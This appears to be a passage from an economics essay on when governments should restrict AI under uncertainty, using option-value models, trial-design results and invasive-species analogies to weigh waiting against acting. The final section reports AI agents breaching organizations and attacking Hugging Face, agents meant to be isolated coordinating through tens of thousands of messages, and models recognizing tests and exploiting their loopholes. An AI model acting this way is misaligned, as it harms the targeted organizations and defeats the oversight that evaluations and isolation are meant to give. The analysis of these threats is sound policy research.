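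In the utility function that economists use most, a single number, γ, determines both prudence and risk aversion. At consumption c, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Someone with γ = 1 is indifferent to a bet with even odds of doubling or halving consumption, and someone with a lower γ would take it. Surprisingly, then, a society more willing to take risks is the one that should do more now when it expects to learn.

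Knowledge makes a society richer as well as better informed. If scientific progress lets people get four times as much consumption from whatever they have kept in reserve, each unit of the reserve becomes more productive, but people who consume four times as much also value an extra unit of consumption less.

| γ | Value of an extra unit of consumption, compared with before | Value of keeping one more unit in reserve |
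|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | 4 × ½ = 2 |
| 1 | ¼ | 4 × ¼ = 1 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ |

With γ = ½, the prospect of progress doubles the value of the reserve, so people should consume less now. With γ = 2, it cuts the value to a quarter, so they should consume more now and let their better-informed successors manage with less. Unlike the model of Gollier and colleagues, this example has no uncertainty, but the dividing line is the same.

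Economists commonly assume that γ is 1 or more, which would make learning an argument for less prevention. This is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the calculation assumes that more consumption can make up for damage, but citizens who had lost all influence over their government might not regard higher incomes as compensation. Estimates of γ from savings or insurance provide little evidence of how they would value that loss.

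In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich distinguish three effects that might support precaution: the irreversibility effect, a precautionary effect that comes from people's preferences, and aversion to ambiguity. In a separate book chapter, they concede that the usual advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis because other effects interfere with it, such as people's wish to pass on more wealth when the future is uncertain.

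Ambiguity means that people do not know the probabilities, which is surely true of AI. Basili (1998), in *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty*, extended quasi-option value to this case by letting the weights on possible events add up to less than one. In the dam example, the authority might give each possibility a weight of only 0.4 and treat the missing 0.2 as if the worse result would happen. Damming now is then worth 10 + 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 50 = 4, instead of 15. Waiting to learn is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24, instead of 30, so the advantage of waiting rises from 15 to 20.

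But the licensing law from the first section had the same figures as the dam. If a government were equally unsure about the law's effects, its reluctance to pass the law would increase by the same amount.

### Learning by use

In all these models, evidence arrives whatever society does. Gans drops this assumption in a two-period model. Society chooses the share of possible uses in which it adopts AI, x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. If AI is harmful, full adoption also does damage d, which exceeds b. The probability that AI is harmful is m, and D is the discount factor. With b = 1, d = 4 and D = 0.9, a society that could learn nothing would adopt AI fully if m were below b/d, or 0.25, and otherwise not at all.

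Gans assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals x₁. Full adoption is sure to reveal the harm, while a society that adopts nothing learns nothing. If no harm appears, belief in it falls to

m(1 − x₁) / [m(1 − x₁) + 1 − m]

Consider first a society that can give AI up again. If it adopts AI fully, it expects b − md in the first period. It then knows whether AI is harmful and continues only if it is not, which is worth D(1 − m)b. Full adoption is worthwhile if these add up to more than zero:

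m ≤ (1 + D)b / (d + Db) = 1.9/4.9 = 0.39

So when society can discover harm only by using AI, it should adopt AI even at some probabilities of harm that would otherwise rule it out. At m = 0.3, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second. The January 2024 draft has d − Db in the denominator, which would raise the limit on m to 0.61. This appears to be a sign error, because at m = 0.5, below that limit, the draft's own payoff equation gives a loss of 1 in the first period and a gain of only 0.45 in the second.

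If society can never give AI up, a larger first step is more likely to reveal harm but also leaves more AI in place if harm appears. The expected payoff is

(x₁ + D)(b − md) + Dm(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁)

The second term is the contribution of learning. It is zero at both extremes, because society learns nothing if it adopts nothing and can change nothing if it adopts everything. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best first step:

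x₁ = ½ + (b − md) / [2Dm(d − b)]

At m = 0.2, this is ½ + 0.2/1.08, or 69 per cent. (The draft's printed formula, which does not follow from its payoff equation either, would give 94 per cent.) If no harm appears, belief in it falls from 20 to 7 per cent, and society adopts AI everywhere. The best first step is full adoption when m is below 0.15, half adoption when it is 0.25, and no adoption when it is above about 0.29.

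Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, where evidence comes from time and research without any adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The next table applies his payoff equations to an optimistic society, which would adopt AI if it could learn nothing, and a pessimistic one, which would not. The calculations assume that lab learning always reveals any harm before the second period.

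| Source of evidence | Optimist (m = 0.2), reversible | Optimist, irreversible | Pessimist (m = 0.27), reversible | Pessimist, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Time or research | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use | 100% | 69% | 100% | 45% |

The familiar advice to wait and learn applies in only one cell, that of an optimist who will learn from time or research and cannot reverse adoption. There, the prospect of learning reduces adoption from 100 per cent to zero. If evidence comes only from use, the same optimist should hold back in less than a third of cases, and the pessimist should adopt more than they otherwise would. Gans keeps these general conclusions in the 2025 version of the paper, published in Economic Policy.

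Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes the paper and concludes that, unless people are already very worried about the harms, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about them during it. Gans doubts that they can learn enough. A laboratory can detect the direct effects of an AI system, but not how people will adapt to it. A school trial, for example, might find that AI makes work harder to assess and discourages pupils, but miss the personalized teaching that would develop over several years. A trial of a social media algorithm might likewise miss harm if the effects on behaviour appeared only after everyone was using it.

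Even good evidence is useful only if there is an alternative to switch to. Gans notes that nuclear power designers chose one type of reactor for military reasons, and that its head start then made safer or more efficient alternatives hard to adopt. The same could happen to AI if harms emerge only after one design has become dominant. He therefore recommends that governments fund research into several designs, including ones that no company currently favours. In a commentary, Gans (2024) also calls for institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption more reversible. Greater reversibility would move society towards the columns of the table where learning by use does the least damage.

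### Small trials

Trials on a limited number of people are a third option besides full adoption and laboratory research. If a small trial could reveal everything, there would be little conflict between learning and caution. *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2011) discusses an earlier model by Freeman, in which developing any part of a wilderness, however small, reveals the value of the whole. The planner should then always develop some of it, but may need to develop only a tiny plot.

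Attanasi and Montesano consider it more realistic that larger developments reveal more. A company that drills deeper, for example, is more likely to discover whether there is oil. They define the "testing value" as what a planner gains from being able to learn by developing as well as from independent research:

Testing value = value with both sources of evidence − value with research alone

Attanasi and Montesano show that this extra source of evidence can lead the planner to preserve more. A planner who might otherwise develop everything has a reason to develop only part, because that leaves something to save if the news is bad. The optimist in Gans's model behaves the same way. When there is no other evidence and adoption cannot be reversed, full adoption is worth 0.38, while a first step of 69 per cent is worth 0.43. The testing value is therefore 0.05, and society adopts less AI.

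They also find that where testing does save part of the resource, it saves more when independent research is more likely to succeed. Research and careful use can therefore support each other. For AI, this weakens the common assumption that a government must choose between studying a system first and learning from its deployment.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to what they call beta testing, in which a developer releases an AI system to a limited group of users before deciding on general release. The chance that the test produces useful information is

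(n/κ)^α

where n is the number of users and κ is the number needed to be certain. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If it is close to 0, even a tiny group is informative. Above κ, further users add no information. For a system that looks too risky to release at once, the best number of testers is

n = κ × [αΛN/κ]^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the whole population. Λ compares the value of being able to release the system later, if it proves safe, with the expected harm to society from each user in the test.

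Suppose a country has 10 million people, α is ½ and Λ is ½. If testing on one million people is enough to be certain, the country should test on all one million. If certainty requires testing on the whole population, it should test on only 625,000 people, because each extra person has the same downside as before but adds less information. That test has just a one in four chance of producing any information.

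Guerreiro and colleagues want a regulator to decide in two stages. The regulator first either permits general release or requires a test, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. Taxing developers for the harm they cause would not work as well, because developers who are too optimistic expect to pay little tax, and a regulator cannot observe what they believe. The two-stage rule doesn't depend on their beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues compare it to the trial schemes that more than 50 financial regulators now run, and to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

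Guerreiro and colleagues' model assumes that society can undo a release. They treat an irreversible release as the special case in which the second period has no weight. Testing is then worthless, and the only choice is between full release and none. This result is more extreme than that of Gans's model, where a partial release is useful even if society can never reverse it, because society can still decide whether to release the rest.

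### Which kind of learning could reveal disempowerment?

Years without visible signs of gradual disempowerment are poor evidence against it, and how poor depends on how visible it would be. Suppose people believe there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is eroding their influence, and they have seen no sign of it so far. If there was a 90 per cent chance that such erosion would be visible by now, their estimate should fall to 2 per cent. If that chance was only 5 per cent, their estimate should fall only to 19 per cent.

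Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, consider a similar problem in climate policy. Warming so far may have been too slight to reveal its long-run damage. They find that the price of carbon emissions should rise faster than the economy grows until warming is large enough to reveal that damage, and more slowly afterwards. By analogy, a government should keep its restrictions on AI until people somewhere have depended on AI heavily enough for any harm to show, even if a few years of light use have gone well.

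Small trials can provide some of this evidence. A government could use AI in ten benefits offices, leave ten others as they are, and check after five years whether staff in the first group can still decide a difficult case without it. The trial would test whether staff lose skill and whether they still overrule the system when it is wrong. It would not test what happens to elections when the state no longer needs tax revenue from workers, because a national tax system cannot be tried in a single town. For that part of the argument, κ is close to the whole population, and the chance of learning from a small trial is poor.

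Trials also have to run long enough. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for harms that emerge late, but they assume that early effects are on average a fair guide to later ones. Disempowerment would probably violate this assumption, because its early effects would look better than its later ones. In the first year, an office gets faster service and still has experienced staff to catch mistakes. The harm appears when those staff retire. A short trial would therefore understate the harm, and testing more people for the same length of time would not correct this.

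This seems to leave learning by use, but wide use may weaken the people who are supposed to notice the harm. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a population that relies on AI assistance and does less exploring of its own. Let a be the level of use, B(a) its current benefit, and H the future value of people's ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems, which depends on their remaining capacity z(a). Private users and society then pursue different goals:

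Private: B(a) + βₚH(z(a))

Social: B(a) + βₛH(z(a)), with βₛ greater than βₚ

Private users give H less weight because others share the benefit of a population that can reason well. If use reduces capacity, they adopt more AI than is best for society, and beyond some level of use the population's capacity collapses. The model assumes this loss rather than demonstrating it, and moderate use can still be good for everyone in the model because some exploratory work is redundant. But Gans's model leaves out the possibility of such a loss, so more use always means a better chance of detecting harm.

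To see how much this matters, suppose we adjust Gans's model so that the chance of detecting harm is 4x₁(1 − x₁). Detection becomes certain when society has adopted AI in half of its possible uses, then its chance falls back to zero at full adoption, because nobody is left who could detect the harm. With m = 0.2 and reversible adoption, the optimal choice in Gans's original model is to adopt AI in every use immediately. In the adjusted model, it is to adopt AI in about 55 per cent of uses. The exact figure depends on a curve chosen for simplicity, but any society that needs independent observers has a reason to keep part of itself independent of AI, even if it is optimistic about AI and could reverse its choice.

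Restriction can then be a way of learning. In *Optimal learning on climate change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) argue that even climate sceptics should want lower emissions, because the climate's response would help show what causes warming. A ministry's yearly week without AI, from the earlier trigger example, would provide evidence in the same way. A government that only expands its use of AI never gets this evidence, however long it waits. Offices that have not yet adopted AI are valuable for the same reason, because without them nobody could tell what the other offices had lost.

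## How a declining capacity to act changes the calculation

In the licensing law example, passing the law at once was worth 15. Waiting was worth 30 if the government would certainly be able to pass the law later, and nothing if it certainly would not. Most real cases lie between these two. If there were a 50% chance that the government could still pass the law, waiting would also be worth 15, and the two choices would be equally good.

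The survival probability, s, is the chance that the capacity to act still exists when the needed information arrives. A simple model shows how high s must be for waiting to make sense. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI.

### What waiting costs

Suppose there is a probability p = 0.1 that AI will disempower people unless somebody intervenes. If the threat is real and nobody acts, society loses L = 1,000. A restriction that removes the threat costs C = 20, whether imposed now or later, and this cost can't be recovered if the threat turns out not to be real. A government that waits will learn whether the threat is real, and the wait itself does no harm.

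Acting now costs 20. Never acting costs pL = 100 on average, so the restriction easily passes the expected-value test. A government that waits pays nothing if the threat is unreal. If the threat is real, the government pays 20 if it can still act, and society loses 1,000 if it can't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

p[sC + (1 − s)L]

| Survival probability (s) | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
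|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 21.6 | Act now, by a small margin |
| 0.7 | 31.4 | Act now |
| 0.5 | 51 | Act now |
| 0 | 100 | Act now |

Waiting and acting are equally good when the expected cost of waiting equals C. Solving for s gives the break-even point:

s = (pL − C) / [p(L − C)] = 80/98, or about 0.82

A government with an 80 per cent chance of keeping its capacity to act should not wait, even though the threat is probably not real and good evidence is coming. Waiting lowers the expected cost by 18, from 20 to 2, if the government keeps its capacity, but raises it by 80, from 20 to 100, if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore justified only if keeping the capacity is at least 80/18, or about 4.4, times as likely as losing it, and an 80 per cent chance makes it only four times as likely.

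Traeger's decision rule gives the same result when the restriction is treated as the irreversible step. The net present value of restricting now, compared with never restricting, is 80. If the capacity to restrict is certain to survive, the simple option value of being able to restrict later is also 80, and the quasi-option value of learning first is 18. If the capacity survives only with probability s, these option values fall to 80s and 18s. The government should act now if 80 is more than their sum, 98s. A decline in capacity therefore reduces the value of waiting without changing the value of the restriction.

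The break-even point depends heavily on how likely the threat is:

| Probability of the threat (p) | Expected cost of never acting | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 30 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.98 |

Two officials who agree that s is 0.7 can therefore reasonably disagree about what to do. One who thinks the threat has a 5 per cent chance of being real should wait, and one who thinks it has a 10 per cent chance should act. More research on the strength of institutions would not settle their dispute unless it greatly changed their estimate of s.

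Whether acting later will be more expensive matters much less than whether it will still be possible. If the restriction would cost 40 later instead of 20, the break-even point would rise only from 0.82 to 0.83, because the government will probably never have to pay that cost. If the capacity to act were certain to survive, the later cost could rise to 200, ten times today's, before waiting became the worse choice. Supporters of waiting are right that it can be the better choice even if regulation becomes harder, but they need to show that regulation will not become impossible.

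Capacity may also weaken without disappearing. Suppose the government can always act later, but a late restriction prevents only part of the loss because some services can no longer run without AI. Waiting is then better only if the late restriction would still prevent at least 82 per cent of the loss. This is almost the same figure as before, so s can also roughly represent the share of the loss that society could still prevent.

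The model's assumption that a restriction adopted today would work favors early action. If a restriction had only an even chance of working, whether the government adopted it now or later, the break-even point would fall to about 0.63. A government that regulates badly has less to lose by waiting, and less still if it would use the time to become more competent, as Winter and Bullock want.

### When the evidence comes too late

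A government might still not know the truth when the wait ends, even if its capacity to act is intact. Suppose it learns the truth in time only half the time. Otherwise it has to decide on today's beliefs and should restrict, since 20 is less than 100. If its capacity survives, waiting now costs 11 on average, halfway between 2 and 20, and so saves 9 instead of 18. Because the possible loss is unchanged, the break-even point rises to 80/89, or about 0.90.

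This assumes that the government is willing to act without proof. If it insists on proof, and proof arrives only half the time, half of all real threats will go unanswered. The expected loss from waiting is then 51 even if the government is sure to keep its capacity to act, so it would do better to restrict at once. Waiting is the better choice for such a government only if the chance of having both the proof and the capacity is above 82 per cent. A promise to act "when the evidence is clear" is therefore a worse reason to wait than a promise to decide by a set date on whatever evidence there is.

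Usually nobody knows when evidence will arrive. Suppose it arrives at a constant yearly rate a, and the capacity disappears at a constant yearly rate h, independently of the evidence. The survival probability is then the chance that the evidence comes first:

s = a/(a + h)

For s to be at least 0.82, the rate of learning, a, must be at least about 4.4 times the rate of decline, h. If the evidence takes five years to arrive on average, the capacity must last at least about 22 years on average. Waiting can lead to a loss even when the evidence is likely to arrive before the capacity declines. If a is twice h, the evidence arrives first two times out of three, but waiting still loses about 35.

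Treating the rates of learning and capacity loss as constant is a simplification. A government that is certain to keep its powers for five years and to have an answer in three can safely wait, even if its powers will collapse in the sixth year. Waiting can be unsafe if evidence is slow at first because harm becomes visible only after years of heavy dependence, when withdrawal is hardest. Whether the answer arrives before the capacity to act is lost matters more than the average rate of either, and how fast society learns and loses its capacity is an empirical question.

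### The average can hide the danger

In the formula, s is the chance that the capacity survives if the threat is real. Losing the capacity matters only if the threat is real, because otherwise there is nothing to prevent. An overall estimate of how often governments keep their capacity can be badly misleading, because it mixes cases where the threat is real with cases where it isn't.

Suppose the capacity is sure to survive when the threat is unreal, but has only an even chance of surviving when it is real. Since the threat is unreal nine times out of ten, the average survival probability is 95 per cent. Someone who put 0.95 into the formula would expect waiting to cost 6.9 and would recommend it. The true cost is

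0.1 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 51

which is more than twice the cost of acting now.

The capacity to act against gradual disempowerment is probably in little danger unless the threat is real. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the threat, workers, voters and officials are losing their leverage, which is part of that capacity. An analyst who studied how well governments had kept control of earlier, less dangerous technologies would mostly be measuring whether the capacity to act survived in cases where its survival did not matter.

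The bias can also run the other way. Jedlička expects a real threat to provoke resistance, which could make the capacity more likely to survive in the cases that matter. If the capacity were certain to survive a real threat and had an even chance otherwise, its average chance of survival would be 55 per cent, but the loss from waiting would be only 2. He and Kulveit and colleagues therefore disagree about the one probability on which the decision depends, the chance that the capacity survives a real threat.

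A similar error can arise when the capacity to act is less likely to survive a more severe threat. Suppose a real threat is equally likely to be moderate, with a loss of 200, or severe, with a loss of 1,800. The average loss is still 1,000. If the capacity always survives the moderate threat but survives the severe one only 80 per cent of the time, it survives 90 per cent of real threats on average. Using these averages, the formula gives a cost of waiting of 11.8, but the correct figure is 19.8, almost as much as acting now. Nearly all of that expected cost comes from severe threats that the government can no longer stop.

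### The option threshold when the option can vanish

The Dixit-Pindyck rule requires benefits to be twice the cost in the standard case, but it assumes that the option to act lasts for ever. McDonald and Siegel also solved a case in which it doesn't. One of their examples is an innovator who is waiting to launch a product when a rival might bring out a better version and make it worthless. They let the value of the project drop to zero at a random date, and found that the solution keeps its form if the yearly rate of loss is added to the discount rate. With h as that rate, the option equation becomes

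½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − (r + h) = 0

A government that loses its capacity differs from the innovator in that the harm continues. But its option to prevent the harm is worth nothing, just like the innovator's option to launch, so the same equation applies. In the standard case, with r and δ at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, it reduces to

0.02 × b(b − 1) = 0.04 + h

When h is 0.1, b is 3.19 and the required ratio, b/(b − 1), falls from 2 to 1.46. The last column of the table gives the value of the option to adopt a policy that costs 100 and has benefits currently worth 100.

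| Yearly rate of loss (h) | Average time until the capacity disappears | Required ratio of benefit to cost | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 2.00 | 25 |
| 1% | 100 years | 1.86 | 23 |
| 5% | 20 years | 1.60 | 17 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.46 | 14 |
| 20% | 5 years | 1.33 | 11 |
| 50% | 2 years | 1.21 | 7 |

Consider the policy whose benefits are 150. If the option lasted forever, waiting until benefits reached 200 would be worth 56, compared with 50 for adopting the policy now. With a 10 per cent yearly rate of loss, waiting is worth only 40, so the government should adopt the policy now. Even a small rate of loss can make adopting now better than waiting when the benefits are well above the cost.

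Slow erosion can lower the threshold even more. If there is no sudden loss but the benefits a policy could still achieve shrink by an average of 5 per cent a year, the required ratio is 1.33, compared with 1.60 for a 5 per cent yearly rate of sudden loss. The ratio is lower because the benefits tend to shrink while the government waits, whereas a government facing sudden loss can still hope for them to grow for as long as it keeps its capacity.

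*Strategic investment under uncertainty* makes the same distinction for firms that may lose a market to competitors. It treats expected competition as a steady cost of waiting and random competition as the risk of a sudden drop in profits, and both favour earlier investment. It also notes that this approach does not explain why competitors enter. The rate h has the same limitation. In reality it would depend on how hard AI companies lobby, how quickly ministries buy their products and whether anyone maintains the old skills, and a government can influence all of these.

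McDonald and Siegel's solution also requires the sudden loss to be unrelated to changes in the project's value. For AI, a government's capacity to act may be most likely to fail when the harm, and so the benefit of acting, is greatest. A government that waited for the benefit to rise would then be waiting for conditions in which it could no longer act. The ratios in the table are probably too high for that case.

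The required ratio never falls below 1, however large h becomes. Pindyck makes the equivalent point that when delay is extremely costly, the choice is in effect now or never, and the ordinary expected-value test applies again. In his widget factory example, building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386, so an investor should build at once if the chance of still being able to build next year is below 78 per cent. But if the factory cost $1,200 instead of $800, building now would lose $100 on average and would not be worthwhile, however high the risk of being shut out of the market.

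The same is true of restricting AI. If the threat has a 1 per cent chance of being real, the restriction costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of only 10, so even a government certain to lose its capacity to act tomorrow should not adopt it. "Act while you still can" is a good answer only to someone who accepts that a measure is worth its cost but wants to wait for better evidence.

### Measures that preserve the capacity

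A capacity-building measure can be worthwhile even when the restriction it makes possible fails the expected-value test today. For example, it might be worthwhile for a ministry to keep enough trained clerks to run its benefits office without AI, even if restricting AI there fails that test now.

Take the 1 per cent threat again. With s at 0.5, waiting costs

0.01 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 5.1

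If keeping the clerks raises s to 0.9, the cost of waiting falls to 1.18. The measure is worth the difference, 3.92, so the government should be willing to spend up to about a fifth of the restriction's cost on it, even though it believes that the threat is almost certainly not real and that restricting AI now would be a mistake. The clerks are valuable because the government will use them only if the evidence points to a real threat.

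At p = 0.1, by contrast, a government with s at 0.7 would restrict AI at once, at a cost of 20, because waiting would cost 31.4. Raising s to 0.9 lowers the cost of waiting to 11.8, so the gain is 20 − 11.8 = 8.2. An advocate of capacity-building who compared 11.8 with the 31.4 cost of waiting unprepared would claim a gain of 19.6, more than twice the real benefit.

| Improvement in s | Value if p = 0.01 | Value if p = 0.1 |
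|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.96 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 3.92 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.98 | 9.8 |

Every improvement in s counts equally if the threat is the less likely one, because the government will wait anyway. For the more likely threat, an improvement has no value unless it raises s above 0.82, because a half-finished programme would still leave immediate restriction as the better choice. People who think the threat is serious should therefore ask for a preparation programme large enough to raise s above that level, or else for immediate restriction.

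Preparation can also speed up learning, but faster learning and slower loss of capacity can each be too little without the other. Suppose evidence arrives at a yearly rate of 20 per cent and the capacity to act disappears at a yearly rate of 10 per cent, so that s is two thirds. Doubling the rate of learning raises s to 0.8, and so does halving the rate of loss. At p = 0.1, either change alone leaves the cost of waiting at 21.6, which is still above the cost of 20 for restricting at once. Together they raise s to 0.89 and reduce the cost of waiting to 12.9, a gain of 7.1 over restricting at once. A government that funded the testing of models but let its own expertise decline might therefore gain nothing from the testing.

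A partial restriction can serve the same purpose. Suppose a rule that kept AI out of a few essential services cost 5 and raised s from 0.7 to 0.95. The total cost would be 11.9 (5 for the rule plus 6.9 for waiting), compared with 20 for a full restriction and 31.4 for waiting without any restriction. With the 1 per cent threat, the same rule would be worth only 2.45, less than it cost. Measures that preserve the capacity to act still have to pass an expected-value test, but the test should include what they add to later decisions.

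This limits the argument that almost any preparation is worth trying. Winter and Bullock would accept a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. If such a measure had a 5 per cent chance of raising s from 0.5 to 0.9, it would be worth about 0.2 against the 1 per cent threat, or one hundredth of the cost of the restriction. That may justify a reporting rule that takes companies a few hours, but it would not justify a large permanent staff unless the loss were far greater than 1,000.

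### Invasive species and tipping points

A government facing an invasive species has a similar choice. It can start an expensive control programme early, when the species may turn out to be a minor nuisance, or wait while it spreads. Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, calculated when to start control for five species: bighead carp, silver carp, muskrat, Japanese beetle and cereal leaf beetle. They used records of past invasions to estimate how fast and how unpredictably each one spreads. To make the species comparable, they assumed that each began with a range of half a kilometre, could eventually spread 1,784 km and did $5,000 of damage at first, with damage growing as its range expanded.

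The results differ sharply for a programme that the government can never cancel:

| Species | Average spread per year | Range at which to begin control |
|---|---|---|
| Bighead carp | 9 km | 405 km |
| Japanese beetle | 9 km | 350 km |
| Silver carp | 18 km | 424 km |
| Muskrat | 22 km | 442 km |
| Cereal leaf beetle | 87 km | At once |

At these average speeds, the government would wait about 20 years before controlling the muskrat and almost 50 before controlling the bighead carp. Its programme against the cereal leaf beetle would start immediately and cut the rate of spread by about 80 per cent, compared with 18 to 38 per cent for the other species. If the government could cancel a programme later, it should start controlling all five species immediately.

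Greater uncertainty about the damage lengthens the wait for the four slower species. For the bighead carp, the starting point moves from 405 to 657 km at the highest uncertainty Sims and colleagues consider, while for the cereal leaf beetle it doesn't move. The general claim that uncertainty favours waiting therefore holds in this model only when little is lost during the wait. However, the evidence for this contrast is thin because it comes from a single fast species and from damage figures that Sims and colleagues assumed.

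The cost of control in their model depends on how far a species could spread, not on how far it has already spread. Control therefore doesn't become more expensive as the species advances, but there is less territory left to protect. This resembles a slow erosion of the capacity to act more than a sudden loss. By analogy, a government that is equally unsure about the harm in two services could wait longer in the one where dependence on AI grows slowly, and should act early in the one where it grows fast.

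Governments usually respond to an invasive species well after they detect it. Sims and Finnoff (2013), in *When is a “wait and see” approach to invasive species justified?*, found that this delay makes sense for species that spread slowly and predictably. A late response may therefore be a mistake when a species spreads quickly.

Sudden loss appears in models of tipping points. *Uncertainty, Irreversibility and the Optimal Timing of Large-Scale Investments in Protected Species* (Speir, Pittman and Tomberlin, 2015) considers when an authority should restore a habitat damaged by a large dam. The authority has a reason to delay the expense if the damage merely fluctuates, but a reason to hurry if the ecosystem might jump to an irreversible state, such as the extinction of a species. The authority could still restore the river after an extinction, but that would not bring back the lost fish.

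*Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes two thresholds. Damage becomes irreversible at the environmental threshold, and control becomes worth its sunk cost at the economic threshold. If the environmental threshold comes first, the irreversible damage is inevitable. The paper's example is the spread of Asian carp from the Mississippi towards the Great Lakes, where the fish are generally thought to be impossible to eradicate once established.

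Suppose the benefits of the policy that costs 100 start at 100, and the government will lose its capacity to act if they ever reach a tipping point of 170. A government that follows the old rule and waits for 200 will never be able to act, so its option is worth nothing. If it knows about the tipping point and acts just before 170, the option is worth 24, almost as much as the 25 it would be worth with no tipping point. If the tipping point were at 90, below the cost of the policy, the government could never justify acting in time.

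Nobody knows where the tipping point is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, the government should act when benefits reach 133, and its option is worth 12.5. If the government could learn the exact point in advance, the option would be worth about 19 on average. Research into when the capacity to act would fail is therefore valuable even if it provides no information about how harmful AI is. A ministry that worked without AI for one week each year would be doing this kind of research.

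The risk of a tipping point does not always justify early action. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, note that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. They reconsider this result for damage triggered by a tipping point, and suggest that some lasting disputes over environmental policy come from different beliefs about how irreversible the damage is. The same could be true of AI, where people who agree on the harm may still disagree about whether anyone could undo it.

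The right time to act can also vary from place to place. *Control of Invasive Species* examines miconia, a shrubby tree that threatens water supplies and forests in Hawaii. It finds that the best policy is to reduce the population immediately on Oahu, Maui and the island of Hawaii, but to defer control spending on Kauai. A government could likewise restrict AI at different times in different services, acting now where staff are quickly losing the ability to work without AI and waiting where they still do much of the work themselves.

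## Whether evidence arrives before the capacity to act is lost

Waiting is better than acting now only if society learns much faster than it loses the power to respond. In the earlier example, where the threat had a 10 per cent chance of being real, learning had to be more than four times as fast as that loss. Nobody has measured either speed for AI, but there is some evidence about both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no policy recommendations, so it does not judge which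 mistake is worse.

In this wording, the drawback of waiting is the harm that society suffers in the meantime. Once a government had its evidence, it could presumably still act on it. Kolt and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think it may be too late to intervene effectively by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems do, and that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time even as the evidence for it improves. A government could therefore wait for proof that AI was harmful, receive it, and correctly conclude that a restriction was no longer worthwhile. That decision would look careful and well informed, even though the government had lost its chance to intervene effectively by waiting.

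### How old the evidence is when it arrives

The safety report appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, so a minister who consulted it in December 2026 was relying on evidence at least a year old. One measure of how much AI changes in a year is the time horizon used by METR, which tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in 50 per cent of attempts. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that such horizons were doubling about every four months, although the institute required success in 80 per cent of attempts. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year.

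Careful experiments also take time. A randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Some incidents became public much sooner:

| What happened | What the public learned | Delay | Growth in the time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | That an attack had taken place | 3 days | 1.02-fold |
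| The same attack | How the agents had worked together | About 6 weeks | 1.3-fold |
| Anthropic's models breached three organizations, from April 2026 | That the breaches had taken place | Up to 4 months | Up to 2-fold |
| The biology trial | Its results | About 6 months after it ended | 2.8-fold |

The last column assumes a steady four-month doubling, which nobody can now confirm. METR, whose measurements are used here to estimate how fast evidence goes out of date, considers them unreliable above 16 hours with its present tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that length in the spring of 2026.

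Evidence of danger stays useful longer than evidence of safety. If models from mid-2025 had given novices dangerous help, newer models would probably do the same. But a weak model's failure to give such help is little evidence that a stronger one would also fail. A government waiting for evidence of safety therefore has to keep repeating its tests, while one waiting for evidence of danger may need only one sound study that finds it.

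The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because its victim had a reason to disclose it. Hugging Face did so on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic's breaches also had victims, but the breaches did not become public until 30 July.

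Tests before release, which should provide earlier warning, are becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. They also describe an "evaluation gap", where a model's performance in tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk outside them. Running more tests will not speed up learning much if each test reveals less.

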